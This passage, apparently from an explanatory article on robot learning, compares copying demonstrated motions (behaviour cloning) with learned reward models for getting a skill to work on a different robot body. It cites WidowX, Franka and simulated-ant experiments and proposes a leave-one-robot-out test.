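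| Human supervision | Demonstrations on the source robots | Demonstrations, and for general reward models failures too | Both of these, plus scene resets |
| If the old motion is impossible | Can recombine motions from its training data | Can find a new one, as the ant did | With DSRL, limited to motions the policy can produce |

The learned reward's clearest advantage is in the last row. A cloned policy doesn't measure how well a fold went, so if robot B's arms can't make robot A's motion, it provides nothing to guide a search for another. But a cloned policy can work on the first attempt, while a learned reward requires training by trial and error. The ant could fall over in a simulator as many times as training required, but that many failures would be impractical for a real robot folding real shirts.

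Combining a cloned policy with a learned reward is the most practical approach, but it makes the original claim harder to test. In the WidowX and Franka experiments, training with the learned reward started from a cloned policy that sometimes succeeded, so we can't tell how well the reward would have worked alone.

Of these experiments, the disabled ant comes closest to a matched comparison, because the copied policy and the learned reward both came from demonstrations of the same ant. The learned reward performed clearly better, but the policy had been copied from only one body. None of the experiments with pooled robot data compares a copied policy with a learned reward on the same unfamiliar robot.

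Researchers could now run such a test by leaving one robot out of the recordings that train both the policy and the reward model, then trying all three routes in the table on that robot. They should include at least one task where the left-out robot can't physically make the demonstrated motion, since the two routes should differ most there.
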